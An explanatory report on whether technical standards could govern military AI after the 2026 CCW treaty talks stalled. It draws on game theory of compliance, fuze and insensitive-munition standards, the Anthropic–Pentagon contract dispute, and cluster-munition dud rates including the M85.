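# Technical standards as a way to govern military AI

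## What is a technical standard, and why consider standards for military AI?

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets, by consensus, rules or characteristics for common and repeated use. For example, standards specify the pitch of screw threads and how a hospital ventilator must behave when its power fails. Military AI is artificial intelligence used by armed forces, for tasks ranging from sorting intelligence to guiding weapons. Its most disputed form is the autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

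Governments have discussed regulating autonomous weapons since 2014, but their latest attempt to start negotiating a treaty failed on 21 November 2026. At a review conference in Geneva, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. They did not decide whether it would be legally binding, after Russia and the United States resisted a mandate to negotiate. With a treaty at least two years away, technical standards are one of the remaining tools. Armed forces already use them for ammunition, fuel and radios, and engineers could write them for the testing and reliability of AI. How far they could substitute for a treaty, especially between rival powers, is an open question.

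### The treaty talks in Geneva

The CCW, which dates from 1980, is a framework treaty to which states attach protocols, each with rules for one category of weapon. It has five protocols, including one on blinding lasers. States adopted the most recent, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003, as Løvold (2026) notes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The author, Magnus Løvold, covers the AI weapons talks for a newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and this affects the judgements in his reports more than the chronology.

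Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that experts met informally on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and that the parties then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which let delegates draft rules before deciding whether they would be legally binding. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

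Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the review conference to move straight to negotiations. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes their plan for twenty-five days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol before that year's annual meeting. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the committee dealing with the question, proposed a slower timetable of fifteen days in 2027 and fifteen more in 2028.

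Russia objected to the agenda on the opening Monday of the talks on AI weapons, and delegates continued informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the draft through the last night. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the negotiating proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. The majority then made concessions in steps, from a "protocol" to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions, and Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference had been removed.

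Under the final decision, the expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to the legal news service Jurist. The parties have therefore given themselves until 2028 to answer the question they set aside in 2023.

Consensus in the CCW means that a decision passes only if no party objects. One state can stop a proposal that the other 127 support, so a delegation that wants any result has to draft text that the most reluctant government will accept. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that several supporters of a treaty softened their demands in the final hours for fear of leaving with nothing, as *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports. The rule also covers procedure, so an objection to an agenda can hold up a conference.

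How many states wanted binding rules depends on what one counts:

- Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign coalition's tally at the middle of the conference. It includes states that were merely open to negotiating such an instrument.
- Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, put the number behind binding rules at around 100.
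- Over 70 states had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft, and 66 of them were CCW parties, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). A year earlier Brazil had spoken for 42 countries on the same point, as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records.
- On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee for a resolution that urged the CCW to advance to negotiations on "an instrument". Nine abstained. The five against were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

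The figure of 163 overstates the support for new law, since an "instrument" can be voluntary. A better estimate is about 100 states, roughly half of UN members. That might have been enough to open negotiations under a majority rule, but under consensus it only kept a protocol possible.

The core of the dispute is whether existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. Russia contends that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already covers them, while the United States prefers voluntary norms. Most of the governments at the conference replied that the existing laws of war did not anticipate machines that make targeting decisions. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, while France wanted a hybrid document and Germany an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol.

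Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, had asked for binding rules within a year. Afterwards, the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. The decision obliges the expert group to produce a text by a fixed date, which the CCW had previously required only for "elements". But the parties will have to adopt that text under the same consensus rule, and the same objectors will be present.

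Armed forces are already pursuing autonomous weapons, but reports differ on how widely they are used. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), written ahead of the conference, describes them as "already a reality" and in widespread development and use. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), is more cautious. It attributes to activists the claim that drones able to strike on their own have been used in some conflicts, and adds that a widespread rollout has not happened. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the conference.

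### Agreements without legal force

States have agreed on a good deal about military AI in non-binding texts. The oldest dates from 2019, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) endorsed eleven guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons. They accepted that humanitarian law applies fully to such weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, since accountability cannot pass to a machine. They also accepted that risk assessment should be part of designing, testing and deploying any weapon that uses emerging technology. Because the CCW works by consensus, Russia, China and the United States all endorsed these principles.

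The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI as a whole, including software that is not used in weapons. States that endorse it pledge to give each system a well-defined use, test it rigorously for that use throughout its life, and keep the ability to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. More than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not.

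The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023, are a third line of diplomacy, but they have gradually lost the support of the United States and China. Both countries backed the closing call to action at The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, about sixty countries, including the United States, endorsed a "blueprint for action", but China did not. In Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. Britain, France, Germany and South Korea were among the signatories. Pearson recounts in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* that the United States and China both refused, although the text was non-binding. Pearson blames the American reversal on the Trump administration, which abandoned a diplomatic effort that its predecessor had led.

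The remaining forum is the UN General Assembly, which has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons each year since 2023. Resolution 79/62 of December 2024 led to consultations in New York open to all states, including those that do not belong to the CCW. Separate resolutions cover military AI more broadly. The Assembly decides by majority, so no state has the veto that every party has in the CCW. But Assembly resolutions do not create law, which the CCW can do.

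All of these texts lack the detail that people need to build or buy a weapon. For example, the guiding principles mention testing, the Political Declaration includes a strongly worded call for it, and drafts of the expert group's text have also covered it, but none of them contains a number. An officer deciding whether a drone is fit for service needs to know how many trials it should undergo, in what weather and against which decoys, and how many wrong targets count as a failure. States that have promised rigorous testing can each answer those questions as they please, and nobody can show that one of them has broken the promise. Engineers write standards to settle questions like these.

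### Standards and the checks around them

EN 1078, the European standard for bicycle helmets, shows how a technical standard works. A laboratory fits the helmet to a dummy head containing an accelerometer and drops it onto a flat steel anvil at about 5.4 metres per second, close to 20 kilometres an hour. It drops other samples onto a kerb-shaped anvil at a slightly lower speed. The head must not decelerate at more than 250 times the acceleration of gravity in either test. The laboratory heats, chills and artificially ages the samples beforehand, because helmets also need to protect riders in hot and cold weather and after years of use.

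*Conformity assessment* is any check that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. The helmet's maker can do it in its own workshop, a bicycle-hire company can do it on a sample before placing an order, or either can pay an outside laboratory. *Certification* is a narrower term for an independent body's written statement that the helmet meets EN 1078. *Accreditation* is formal recognition that a certifier or laboratory is competent, which gives buyers a reason to trust a certifier they have never heard of. In most countries a national body grants it after auditing the staff, equipment and methods.

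The same helmet helps to separate a standard from the other instruments that people often confuse with it.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Cycling | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of principles | Whoever chooses to sign | Nobody in law | A pledge that cyclists deserve protection from head injury | The eleven guiding principles of 2019 |
| Policy | An organisation, for itself | Its own members or staff, until it changes its mind | A racing federation's rule that competitors wear helmets | A defence ministry's directive on autonomous weapons |
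| Technical standard | A recognised standards body | Nobody, until a law, contract or order requires it | EN 1078 | A method for testing how often a system picks the wrong target |
| Law | A legislature, or states by treaty | Everyone under its jurisdiction, or every party | EU rules on protective equipment | A CCW protocol |

In practice, these instruments are often used together. EU law sets broad safety requirements for helmets, and the standard EN 1078 supplies the detail. Authorities presume that a helmet that meets EN 1078 satisfies the legal requirements on the points the standard covers, which gives makers a reason to follow it. They can prove compliance another way, but few have reason to.

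The European Union has begun to use the same method for civilian AI, but its AI Act exempts defence and national security, as Pearson points out. A standard for a military AI system therefore starts without the legal backing that a cycle helmet standard has. Its force has to come from a purchasing contract, an alliance commitment, a commander's order, or the self-interest of the military concerned.

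Standards bodies have one advantage over the CCW, where a single state can veto a rule. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the best known civilian standards body, defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, and adds that it need not mean unanimity. A draft international standard passes if two-thirds of the countries that take an active part in the work approve and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative, so a lone objector cannot block it. But members are free not to adopt the standard, so the objector can ignore it. The advantage may therefore be small for military AI, where the reluctant states are the ones with the most advanced weapons.

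Certification also covers less than buyers tend to assume. A bicycle helmet that passes EN 1078 protects its wearer in a fall at about 20 kilometres an hour onto a flat surface or a kerb, but the test does not cover a collision with a lorry. Cyclists can accept that gap because drivers do not try to exploit it, but an enemy who knew which conditions a weapon's tests had covered would have a strong reason to create different ones.

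### What it would take to govern

Many standards govern very little. To govern military AI, a standard has to change what a military builds or does. If it only describes existing practice, every state can adopt it without changing any weapon. Signs of an effect would be a system that went back to its designers after failing a test, a firm that lost a contract because it lacked a certificate, or a unit that left a capability switched off because nobody had tested it for the terrain. The number of states that adopt a standard does not measure any of these effects.

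A standard also has to hold when a military would gain by breaking it. Most rules hold while they are easy to follow. The pressure comes in a war, or when one side gains a technical lead, and a ministry could field a weapon months sooner by skipping the trials. Holding under that pressure is hard, and treaties do not always manage it. Al-Monitor (2026) mentions that European states have recently withdrawn from the treaty banning landmines because of threats from Russia. Standards should be judged by the same test as treaties. Years of peacetime compliance are weak evidence either way, since they do not show what a military would do under pressure.

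Finally, a standard has to reach rivals as well as allies. Allies find it easiest to agree on common rules, and they have practical reasons to do so because their forces fight together. But much of the pressure to field autonomous weapons quickly comes from fear of what an opponent will field first, and a rule that the opponent ignores does not relieve that pressure. A standard that only allies adopt can still make their weapons safer for their own soldiers and for civilians near the fighting, but it does not bind both sides, as states wanted a treaty in Geneva to do.

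How hard these conditions are to meet depends on what a rule requires of the military that follows it. An own-safety rule, such as one that stops shells exploding in a military's own depots, benefits that military whatever its rivals do. A coordination rule, such as which of two ships gives way, benefits each side as long as the other follows it too. A restraint rule requires a military to give up an advantage, so each side is tempted to break it while the other complies. The "prohibitions and restrictions" that Russia reportedly refused to accept in the Geneva text would have been mostly restraint rules.

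## Why would a state follow a standard that no treaty enforces?

Civilian firms follow thousands of standards that no law requires, because a firm that ignores one can lose customers or contracts, get sued, or make products that do not work with those of other firms. Some of these pressures are weaker for armed forces, because they do not sell anything, courts rarely let anyone sue them, and trade law exempts government weapons purchases from most of its rules. A military's own interest in a rule therefore matters more than outside pressure, and the strength of that interest depends on the kind of rule.

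### Where civilian standards get their force

The need for market access is usually the strongest pressure on civilian firms to follow a standard, as with EN 1078 for makers of bicycle helmets. The World Trade Organization, whose members include China, Russia and the United States, extends this pressure across borders. Under Article 2.4 of its *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, members must base their regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. A voluntary ISO standard can therefore become part of the law in many countries at once.

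A missile maker does not face a market of this kind. Its customers are governments, and its ability to export depends more on licences and alliances than on conformity with a standard. Market access does affect armed forces indirectly when they buy commercial goods. A small quadcopter designed for photographers already meets civilian rules on radio interference and battery safety when an army buys it, but those rules do not cover what the drone may attack.

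Standards can reach armed forces directly through procurement. A defence ministry can write a standard into a contract and refuse delivery of anything that fails it, and it is often its suppliers' largest customer. But the ministry chooses the standard and can also waive it, so the contract constrains the firm much more than the state.

Liability and insurance encourage firms to follow standards because accidents are expensive. A firm that is sued can cite a standard as evidence that it took reasonable care, and an insurer may charge more, or refuse cover, without a certificate. For this reason, American fire insurers funded the early work of Underwriters Laboratories, now one of the largest certifiers. But governments mostly carry their own risks, and commercial policies commonly exclude war. In the United States, the Supreme Court's *Feres* decision (1950) bars service members from suing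 the government over injuries that arise from their service. Its *Boyle* decision (1988) protects contractors from claims over a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor passed on the dangers it knew about. This gives contractors a strong reason to meet the specification but little reason to exceed it.

Compatibility is the only pressure to follow standards that affects armies much as it affects telephone makers. Allied forces that share ammunition, fuel couplings and radio protocols can supply and talk to each other, and a country that uses different standards loses that benefit. Rivals mostly want to avoid compatibility, since no army wants its enemy to read its messages or fire its captured shells. But they do gain from sharing a few conventions, such as signals that keep ships from colliding.

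### The security exceptions in trade law

A government could not be taken to the WTO for ignoring an international standard when it buys a weapon, because Article 1.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade excludes specifications that government bodies write for their own purchases, such as an army's requirements for a drone. A government that regulated military products in some other way would still have room to depart from international standards, because Article 2.2 lists national security among the legitimate objectives of a regulation. Article 5.4 allows departures from international guides on conformity assessment for the same reason, and Article 10.8.3 allows a member to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

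Purchasing specifications fall under the WTO's *Revised Agreement on Government Procurement* (2012), which opens public contracts to foreign bidders. It directs purchasers to base technical specifications on international standards where appropriate. Article III allows a party to take any action "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests when buying arms, ammunition or war materials, or in procurement indispensable for national defence. The phrase "it considers" leaves most of the judgement to the buyer. In 2019, in Ukraine's case against Russian transit restrictions, a WTO panel ruled that similar wording in the main agreement on goods does not exempt a government entirely from review. But a panel would only check whether the purchase belongs to one of the listed categories, and buying a weapon plainly does.

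China and Russia, two of the most important military powers, have not joined the procurement agreement. WTO Plurilaterals' *Agreement on Government Procurement* lists both as still negotiating their accession, and India as an observer.

These exceptions remove a duty to use international standards, but they do not stop a defence ministry from choosing to use one.

### When the supplier sets the terms: the Pentagon and Anthropic

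A supplier can also try to write limits into a contract, an approach tested by a dispute that began in 2025. Anthropic, an American AI company, makes the language model Claude, which US defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Its terms for military customers allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those two. Its case was partly technical, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake.

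On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without restrictions. When the deadline came, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label.

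Congress created that label to address the risk that an adversary might sabotage military systems. In a four-page justification, the Pentagon raised the fear that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. It also counted the contract terms as a risk, because they would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law" (DoW is the Department of War, the administration's name for the defence department). The court found that Anthropic had no technical way to reach a deployed model. Anthropic also could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it could not have detected a breach of its terms.

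Courts have split on whether the government could lawfully label Anthropic a supply chain risk. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Hegseth's designation broke the statute he had relied on. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which the legal blog Notice & Comment describes as rarely used. The majority found "ample support" for the label, and one of the three judges dissented (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.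 Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear it. The court had announced no decision by early December 2026, so the appeals ruling stands.

Neither ruling gives a supplier a way to impose limits on a military buyer. Judge Lin, who sided with Anthropic, accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever vendor it likes. Anthropic warns that the appeals ruling exposes firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If that is right, suppliers will become more reluctant to insist on a standard their customer has not asked for. The buyer can also reasonably argue that a vendor with control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty, as Thayer (2026) does in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute,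 which supported the government in the case.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about a limit on use, and a standard for testing might provoke less resistance. With an agreed method for measuring how often a model picks the wrong target, the two sides could have argued over a test result instead of a vendor's judgement. The Pentagon would still have had to accept the method, but it did not object to testing itself. Before each new Claude model entered operational use, the department and its cloud providers ran their own evaluations without Anthropic's supervision. Procurement lets a buyer set requirements for its supplier but gives the supplier very little influence over the buyer.

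### Three games between two states

If outside pressure is weak, a standard will hold only if states benefit from following it. Game theory gives a simple way to check when they do. Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to follow a rule that no court or treaty enforces. The table shows how much each state values each outcome, with A's payoff first.

| Game | Both follow the rule | Only A follows | Only B follows | Neither follows |
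|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-safety | 2, 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Coordination | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 (both use the same alternative) |
| Restraint | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the own-safety game, state A gains 2 by adopting the rule whether or not state B adopts it, so A would keep the rule even if B dropped it. One example would be a standard for keeping a drone's warhead unarmed until the drone is clear of the launch crew. The standard is useful because a military can learn the rule from it instead of from its own accidents.

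The coordination game has two good outcomes, since the states can match on either rule. For example, the uncrewed boats of two navies, A and B, could pass each other on the left or on the right. Once A expects B to pass on the right, passing on the left would lower A's payoff by 2. The rule needs no enforcement after both navies have settled on it, but they need some way to settle on the same rule, and a published standard provides one.

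The restraint game is a prisoner's dilemma. If B complies, A gets 3 by complying and 4 by breaking the rule. If B breaks the rule, A gets 1 by complying and 2 by breaking it too. A gets 1 more by breaking the rule in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both break it and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both complied. Publishing a standard does not change this result, because both states can understand the rule perfectly and still gain by breaking it.

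The political scientist Arthur Stein distinguished two kinds of cooperation between states in *Coordination and Collaboration* (1982). States that only want to avoid a clash need coordination, and once they have agreed on a rule, they have no reason to break it. States that are tempted to cheat need collaboration, which requires them to define cheating and watch for it.

A real standard can mix these games, and a testing standard for autonomous weapons probably would. Long trials delay a weapon, which is a sacrifice if the rival skips them, but they also uncover faults that would kill the military's own soldiers. Suppose that complying in the restraint game also brings a safety benefit of 2, the same amount as in the own-safety game. A then gets 5 by complying and 4 by breaking the rule if B complies, or 3 and 2 if B does not, so A does better by complying whatever B does. This is true whenever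 the safety benefit exceeds 1, the gain from breaking the rule. Much of the case for testing standards between rivals depends on whether it does, which will differ between weapons. An army benefits much more from trials that stop a drone from turning on its own operators than from trials that stop it from mistaking a foreign farmer for a soldier.

### What repetition and detection change

Rival states meet more than once, which gives each of them a way to punish the other. Suppose that A and B play the restraint game again and again, and that each complies until it sees the other break the rule, after which it never complies again. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one. If breaches are always visible, the two choices are worth:

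- 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 / (1 − *w*) for complying throughout
- 4 + 2*w* + 2*w*² + … = 4 + 2*w* / (1 − *w*) for breaking the rule now

A state will keep the rule without a treaty if *w*, the weight it gives the next round relative to this one, is at least ½, because complying is then worth at least as much to it as breaking the rule.

A standard is also harder to sustain when a state gains more by breaking it. If a lone breaker gets 6 instead of 4 because the weapon is nearly decisive, *w* must be at least ¾. War makes compliance harder too, since a government that may lose this year has little reason to care about next year's payoffs.

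Some breaches usually go unnoticed. If the rival notices a breach with probability *q* in each round, complying is in a state's interest only when *q* is at least (1 − *w*) / *w*. For a patient state with *w* at 0.9, a chance of about 11 per cent per round is enough. At 0.6 the chance must be about two in three, and at 0.5 detection must be certain. Better detection can therefore make up for impatience, but not when *w* is below 0.5.

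The historical record fits the model fairly well. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* reviews past attempts to limit weapons and concludes that an agreement's legal status seems to matter little to its success, while reciprocity, the fear that the other side will respond in kind, matters a great deal. It draws on James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. An earlier and longer version of their argument, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Center for a New American Security, 2022), ranks a weapon's military value, which is the temptation payoff in the game, as the most important influence on whether states want limits at all.

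This evidence removes the objection that only a binding treaty can restrain anyone, but it is discouraging for a standard on military AI because violations are hard to detect. Two drones can look identical and run different software, so satellites and radar would not show which one had passed its trials. Inspectors could look inside the drones, but Lamberth and Scharre cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that transparency which reassures a rival may also reveal weaknesses the rival can exploit. In that case, raising *q* lowers the payoff from complying.

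A state that punishes every apparent breach will sometimes punish an accident, as when German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940 and Britain retaliated against Berlin. A standard can help by defining a breach precisely enough for both sides to recognise one. But Lamberth and Scharre found that simple and complete bans have generally held better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. A reliability standard with many conditions about terrain, weather and decoys would be one of these weaker rules.

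### Who chooses the standard

Two sides that both want a common rule can still disagree about which rule to adopt, because each may prefer a different one. In a version of the coordination game that reflects this, matching on A's preferred rule gives A 3 and B 1, matching on B's gives A 1 and B 3, and clashing still gives both nothing. Either rule would hold once both followed it, because a side that broke it alone would get 0 instead of at least 1. But B does better by holding out for its own rule unless it thinks A is more than 75% likely to stick to A's.

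Stephen Krasner studied conflicts of this kind in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), which covers broadcasting, satellite sensing, telecommunications and the allocation of radio frequencies. He argued that where several workable arrangements existed, the distribution of power between states decided which one, if any, they adopted. A powerful state could decide who took part, or move first and leave the others to follow. In military AI, a state whose test ranges, data formats and software already match the proposed standard would gain from it immediately, while its rivals would have to rebuild theirs.

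In *International 'Standards' and International Governance* (2001), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argue that who should write a standard depends on the problem it addresses. Private bodies can do well when the problem is compatibility, because the firms on their committees know the technology and want compatibility. When a standard is meant to stop firms or states from harming others, the people writing it gain by making it weak, so public authority has to play a larger part. On that reasoning, an engineering committee could agree on how to record the results of a weapon's trials, but governments would have to settle how many mistaken targets are too many.

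Expertise does not guarantee influence in private standards committees. *The New Global Rulers* (2011), by Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, surveyed firms in the United States and Europe and found that European firms tended to do better on product standards because each European country has a single national body that feeds its position into ISO early. The American system is split among many competing organisations, so its firms often learned of a proposal late and then had to pay to change their products. Military AI would add another obstacle, because many of the engineers who know most about these weapons work on classified programmes and cannot describe their work to a committee that includes their rivals.

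## Have technical standards limited weapons before?

Armed forces follow some very strict technical standards that no treaty requires, mainly ones that keep weapons from killing the people who store and fire them. Standards meant to protect foreign civilians have a weaker record. Cluster munitions were the fullest test of such standards, because governments had to choose between limiting the weapons' failure rate and banning them.

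### Fuzes and stored explosives

A fuze is the device that sets off a shell, bomb or missile. It has to keep the explosive harmless in the depot, on the lorry and in the gun barrel, and then detonate it at the target. Most First World War fuzes had a single safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to explode by accident. In *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), Stephen Redington, a US Army fuze engineer, recounts that Second World War designers began to require two independent physical signals before a fuze could arm. In an artillery shell, these can be the jolt of firing and the spin from the barrel. Redington adds that most of the safety requirements exist because soldiers and civilians died.

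The American standard MIL-STD-1316, which dates from the 1960s, sets numerical limits on fuze failures. Before anyone starts the arming sequence, no more than one fuze in a million may arm or explode. The limit for arming is one in 10,000 while the shell is still in the barrel, and one in 1,000 from then until it is a safe distance from the crew. NATO's equivalent is STANAG 4187, which each member ratifies separately, as with other NATO agreements.

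Nobody can check a one-in-a-million failure rate by counting failures, because about three million fuzes would have to be tested without one. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E* therefore requires verification only "to the extent practical by test and analysis". The analysis is a fault tree, a diagram of every combination of broken parts and human errors that could set off the fuze, with a probability for each. If a fuze has two independent locks and each fails once in 1,000 cases, both fail together once in a million. Engineers also drop fuzes from 1.5 metres, vibrate them as a lorry would, and expose them to salt fog, dust and sudden temperature changes, according to Delserro Engineering Solutions' *MIL-STD-331 Department of Defense Test Standards*.

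Safety boards of the American army, navy and air force then review the design. They require the maker to disclose exactly how the fuze works. A U.S. Army briefing lists foreign fuzes for American use among the designs the Army's board reviews, and cites STANAG 4187 as a basis for the review.

According to Redington, the boards' guidance also assumes that software or microprocessor logic has around a 100% chance of failing, so the designer has to show that a separate lock would still keep the fuze safe. This approach suits AI because it limits the harm a system can do without requiring anyone to measure its reliability. But it works only where a simple physical lock can prevent the harm, as it can when a drone is beside its launch crew. No such lock can stop a drone in flight from choosing the wrong target.

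Such rules spread without enforcement. NATO's *Safety, Arming and Functioning Systems (SAF Systems) Testing Requirements* (2017) gives the allies common tests. China's military standard for fuzes, GJB 373, has a similar limit of one in a million, although no agreement requires China to have such a standard.

Accidents at sea led to standards for insensitive munitions, which are designed not to detonate in a fire or when struck. On 29 July 1967 an electrical fault launched a rocket across the deck of the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal off Vietnam, and it broke open the fuel tank of a waiting aircraft. The rocket's safety mechanism stopped its warhead from exploding, but bombs lying in the burning fuel began to detonate about a minute and a half later. The disaster killed 134 sailors. A similar fire on USS Enterprise killed 28 in 1969, and in the 1980s the US Navy began a programme to make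 its munitions less sensitive.

Under NATO's standard, STANAG 4439, testers burn a munition in a fuel fire, heat it slowly, shoot it with heavy machine-gun bullets, hit it with a fast steel fragment, fire a shaped-charge jet into it, and detonate an identical munition beside it. The munition may burn but must not explode when it is heated or hit by bullets or fragments. It may explode but must not fully detonate when it is hit by the jet or when the munition beside it detonates. Each trial usually uses only one or two munitions, so a pass shows how the design reacts but does not establish a failure rate.

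Armed forces follow the standard for insensitive munitions less completely than the one for fuzes. American law requires insensitive munitions only "to the extent practicable", and the services have fielded many weapons that fail one or more of the tests. Less sensitive explosives can cost more and replacing old stocks is expensive, so armed forces do not always follow even a rule that protects their own troops.

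### The American 1% rule for cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Some fail to explode, and these duds can kill people for decades. They also endanger the army that fired them. After coalition forces used some 20 million submunitions in the 1991 Gulf War, soldiers nicknamed the contaminated areas "dudfields".

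The United States therefore had its own reasons to want fewer duds. In January 2001 the defence secretary, William Cohen, ordered that submunitions entering full production from fiscal year 2005 should fail less than 1% of the time. Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*, a country profile by the research arm of the campaign for a ban, notes that weapons already in stock were exempt. In 2004 the stock included 5.5 million cluster munitions containing about 728 million submunitions.

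A later defence secretary, Robert Gates, extended the limit from purchases to use in June 2008, three weeks after other governments had agreed on a ban. From the end of 2018, American forces were to stop using cluster munitions that left more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019) calls this requirement "unwaiverable". Only one type in the American stock met it, an air-dropped anti-vehicle weapon called the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, so the policy would have retired more than 99.9% of the arsenal. From 2009 Congress also prohibited exports of cluster munitions that exceeded the 1% limit under any of the conditions in which they were meant to work.

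The rules changed what the United States built. The Pentagon last budgeted for new cluster munitions in 2007. In 2015 the Army began to produce a rocket warhead that scatters 160,000 tungsten fragments instead of bomblets, to replace one that could not meet the limit. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, stopped producing them in 2016 because orders had fallen and sales approvals were hard to get. But weapons that met the limit in tests could still exceed it in war. The campaign group Human Rights Watch examined six attacks with the Sensor Fuzed Weapon by the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen and found failure rates above the 1% limit in at least three.

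### The M85 in tests and in Lebanon

In 2007, when governments were negotiating a treaty on cluster munitions, several of them proposed exempting bomblets with a self-destruct mechanism or a failure rate below 1%. The M85, an Israeli bomblet weighing about 300 grams, was the best available evidence that engineering could solve the problem of unexploded bomblets. A 155-millimetre artillery shell carries 49 of them. If an M85 does not explode on impact, a slow-burning element is meant to set it off a few seconds later.

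In *M85* (2007), King, Dullum and Østern checked whether that exemption made sense. They came from a British bomb-disposal consultancy, Norway's military research institute and Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines. The Norwegian foreign ministry, which was leading the treaty talks, paid for the study, but Norway also had M85s of its own and so had something to lose from the result.

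The test figures came mainly from Norway. In 2006 its army fired 192 shells containing 9,408 M85 bomblets at a flat field of sand and gravel, where acoustic and optical sensors recorded every explosion. The shells left 104 duds, a rate of 1.11%. The rate was 0.92% with a smaller propellant charge and 1.47% with a larger one, which spins the shell faster and damages more bomblets as they leave it.

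For combat figures the team went to southern Lebanon, where Israel had fired M85s in 2006. The Israeli army had not released its firing records, so the researchers reconstructed each strike from what lay on the ground. They counted empty shells to work out how many bomblets had fallen, and clearance teams searched the surface and the soil for duds. The researchers confirmed M85s at 19 places, studied six of them in detail, and had enough evidence at three to calculate a rate:

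| Source of the figure | What it counted | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's tests | Only duds that were fully armed | 0.06% |
| British acceptance tests | All duds | 0.74% |
| Norwegian tests, 2006 | 104 duds from 9,408 bomblets | 1.11% |
| British stock, tested in Norway in 2005 | All duds | 2.3% |
| Lebanon, site 804 | 19 duds from at most 196 bomblets | at least 9.6% |
| Lebanon, site 805 | 17 duds from 147 bomblets | 11.5% |
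| Lebanon, site 601 Alpha | 6 duds from 49 bomblets | 12.2% |

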